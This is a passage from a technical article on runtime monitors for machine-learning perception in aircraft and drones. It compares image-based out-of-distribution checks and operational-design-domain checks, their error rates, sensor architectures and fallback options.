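Out-of-distribution detection, which the input filter performs in Paul and colleagues' runway system, is meant for such cases. The DLR monitor reduces each image to four numbers:

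- Brightness is the average grey value, which reveals under- or overexposure.
- Saturation is the average strength of the colours, which haze can reduce.
- Entropy measures how widely the pixels are spread over the 256 grey levels, and falls when contrast is low.
- The edge value is the share of pixels at which brightness changes sharply.

The team calculated these numbers for the training images, fitted a curve to each distribution and set cut-offs where there were too few examples to trust the network. It also proposed combining the four numbers into a single measure, the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how they vary together. An image can then count as unfamiliar if the combination is unusual, even when each number is ordinary.

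The edge value was at most 0.01 with the tape on and at least 0.1 without it, so any cut-off in between would have separated the two groups perfectly. Brightness, saturation and entropy hardly changed, so a team that had not measured edges would have missed the blur caused by the tape.

A height check can be wrong because of a faulty sensor or an outdated terrain map, but engineers can estimate those errors and set the limit a few metres inside the real one. However, the check cannot detect a condition that nobody listed. An image check can react to unlisted conditions, but only if they change something it measures, and it may also react to harmless changes such as a differently coloured landing pad.

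### How often the checks are wrong

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares both kinds of check on a network that finds the runway during landing. One monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach. Another used DLR's four image measures. The comparison also includes a monitor that rejects an image when the network's internal values differ from those recorded for correct detections.

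The network failed to meet a fairly strict standard for outlining the runway on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. The percentages below are calculated from the published results.

| Monitor | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 77% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image measures | 80% | 19% | 19.9% |
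| Internal values | 80% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 52% | 39% | 17.7% |

The position and image monitors did little better than chance. Rejecting a fifth of the images at random would also have let about 80% of the errors through. Measurement error cannot explain the position monitor's result, because the simulator supplied the position and attitude. Most of the network's errors occurred within the limits, and the network often worked correctly outside them. The DLR limits were much more useful, perhaps because the drone went so far beyond them.

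Dario and colleagues then added fog, blur and noise to the same images. This left the position data unchanged, so only the other two monitors could react. The next table shows the results for the image measures.

| Added effect | Network's error rate | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 24% | 63% | 41% |
| Medium fog | 26% | 24% | 79% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 4% | 94% |
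| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 85% | 22% |
| Light noise | 32% | 0% | Almost 100% |

In heavy fog, the monitor rejected about 95% of the images, although the network was right on 71% of them. With the frosted blur, the network did worse, but the monitor rejected only 19% of the images. The monitor's four measures show how unusual an image is, but they are poor predictors of whether the network will fail. The monitor of internal values rejected far fewer correct outputs in heavy fog, about 13%, but accepted 73% of the wrong ones.

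Dario and colleagues consider frequent rejection acceptable for conditions that are rare in practice. That is reasonable for a damaged camera but harder to accept for fog at an airport where fog is common. They conclude that their monitors reject too many images overall for use in safety-critical systems.

### Separate sensors or shared ones

A monitor can have its own sensors or use those of the main function. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues, 2023) describes a design with an independent sensing channel for conditions known to degrade the ML component. For a network trained in good visibility, this channel could measure light or visibility, so it could still detect fog when the camera image is degraded. A simple sensor with conventional software is also easier to verify than a network. But the design adds confidence only if engineers understand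 well enough which conditions cause poor performance.

The argument for letting the monitor share the main system's perception comes from Jha, Rushby and Shankar's *Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (2020). Fenn and colleagues quote them as saying that the main system's perception will "surely be better resourced and more capable" than the monitor's. Developers put most of their money and testing into the main sensors, so a separate set for the monitor is likely to be less accurate and raise false alarms. If conventional software could interpret the scene well enough for the monitor, the main function could use it too and would not need machine learning.

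Jha and colleagues would instead have the system maintain a model of its surroundings and use it to predict each sensor's next reading. A small difference between the prediction and the reading suggests that the model is sound, while a large one points to a faulty sensor, a misinterpretation or a real change in the world. They acknowledge that this fails when perception is consistently wrong. For example, a car that cannot see red cars never predicts or detects one, so it finds no discrepancy. Jha and colleagues rely on testing before use to remove such faults. Slowly thickening fog might go undetected in much the same way.

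Fenn and colleagues make the disagreement look larger than it is. Jha and colleagues want shared sensors for a monitor that judges planned actions, because it needs a detailed picture of the scene. For a monitor that only checks whether the system is inside its ODD, such as "on a freeway, in daylight", they endorse independent sensing. *Certified Control* (2021), a proposal for self-driving cars, helps explain the difference by arguing that a monitor with simplified perception cannot be easy to verify, sensitive to danger and tolerant of harmless situations all at once. A light meter checking for daylight largely avoids this problem because it does not have to interpret a scene.

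The DLR drone used both arrangements. It took its height, speed and position from a flight controller separate from the camera, while its image check used the camera's own pictures. The image check had to use those pictures because no other sensor on the drone could have detected tape on the lens. It is therefore sensible to use separate sensors to check listed conditions and the main sensor's own data to detect unfamiliar inputs.

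DLR's monitor still lacked any measurement of light or weather. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation* (Torens and Gupta, 2025) describes a follow-up project's plan to build both the monitor and simulated test scenarios, including rain, snow and fog, from one formal model of the ODD. This should keep the tested and monitored limits the same, but a condition missing from the model would also be missing from both the tests and the monitor. The work is in progress and has no published flight results.

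### Missed exits and false alarms

If a monitor fails to detect that the aircraft has left the ODD, any malfunction goes unannounced, while a false alarm causes the loss of a function that was working. Developers can usually reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other.

An invented example shows the size of the trade. Suppose that conditions are outside the ODD on 2% of air-taxi landings and that the monitor misses 5% of these exits. Outside the ODD, the network overlooks a person on the pad 10% of the time. If someone is on the pad, the probability that the aircraft is outside the ODD and gives no warning of any kind is

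0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0001

or 1 in 10,000. Errors inside the ODD come on top of this. Now compare this monitor with a stricter one.

| | Lenient monitor | Strict monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Exits missed | 5% | 1% |
| False alarms inside the ODD | 1% | 10% |
| Person overlooked outside the ODD, without warning | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Landings without the function | 2.9% | 11.8% |
| Share of alarms that are false | 34% | 83% |

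The strict monitor makes an unannounced miss five times less likely, but the aircraft loses the function on about one landing in eight, and most of the alarms are false.

The multiplication assumes that the network is no more likely to fail on the exits that the monitor misses than on the others. It also assumes that people are equally likely to be on the pad in all conditions. If the network failed on every exit that the lenient monitor missed, the probability would be 0.02 × 0.05, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times as high. The frosted blur in Dario and colleagues' test shows how the two failures could coincide, because it nearly doubled the network's error rate but barely affected the image monitor. Dependence can also lower the probability. A height monitor is most likely to miss an exit of a metre or two, where the network probably still works.

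### What takes over

Withdrawing the network's output helps only if something else can do the job or make the job unnecessary. In the DLR design, a pilot takes over and judges from the camera image whether anyone is on the pad. This works if the drone is slightly too fast, but works badly if tape or fog has blurred the image. A remote pilot with no other view sees the same blurred image, so the pilot and the network share a common cause of failure.

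The pilot also needs time to respond. If the aircraft is climbing towards the 50-metre limit at 3 metres per second and the pilot needs five seconds, the warning has to come at 35 metres, halfway up the permitted range. Torens and colleagues suggest several warning levels before the limit. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes learning a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether the system is about to leave its ODD. This could give earlier warning without such a wide fixed margin.

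In some systems, a simpler function can take over. Torens and colleagues describe a taxiing system whose monitor switches to a different network or to a conventional controller. A conventional substitute is harder to find for detecting people in images, and *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) notes that some essential perception tasks can only be solved with machine learning. Fenn and colleagues note that a backup may offer only a reduced "limp home" capability, so designers need to know how often it will be used. A backup meant for rare emergencies would be a poor match for the strict monitor above.

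The remaining option is a manoeuvre that is safe without the function. An air taxi can hover and check again, or fly to another vertiport. But hovering drains the battery, and fog over a city could send many aircraft to the same alternative site at once. The safety assessment has to include these limits on the fallback. An aircraft can sometimes re-enter the ODD instead, for example by slowing down or descending below 50 metres.

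Designers must also decide when the ML component may resume. If visibility fluctuates around its limit, a simple rule would switch the function on and off repeatedly, which could confuse the pilot or disturb the landing. One remedy is to wait until conditions have stayed well within the ODD for some time.

Fenn and colleagues explain that current practice might allow DAL C for a conventional main function if the monitor and backup are at DAL A. For an ML component, the monitor would have to detect every failure condition correctly in all operating conditions, which they doubt is feasible. In Dario and colleagues' first test, the three monitors together missed about half of the network's errors.
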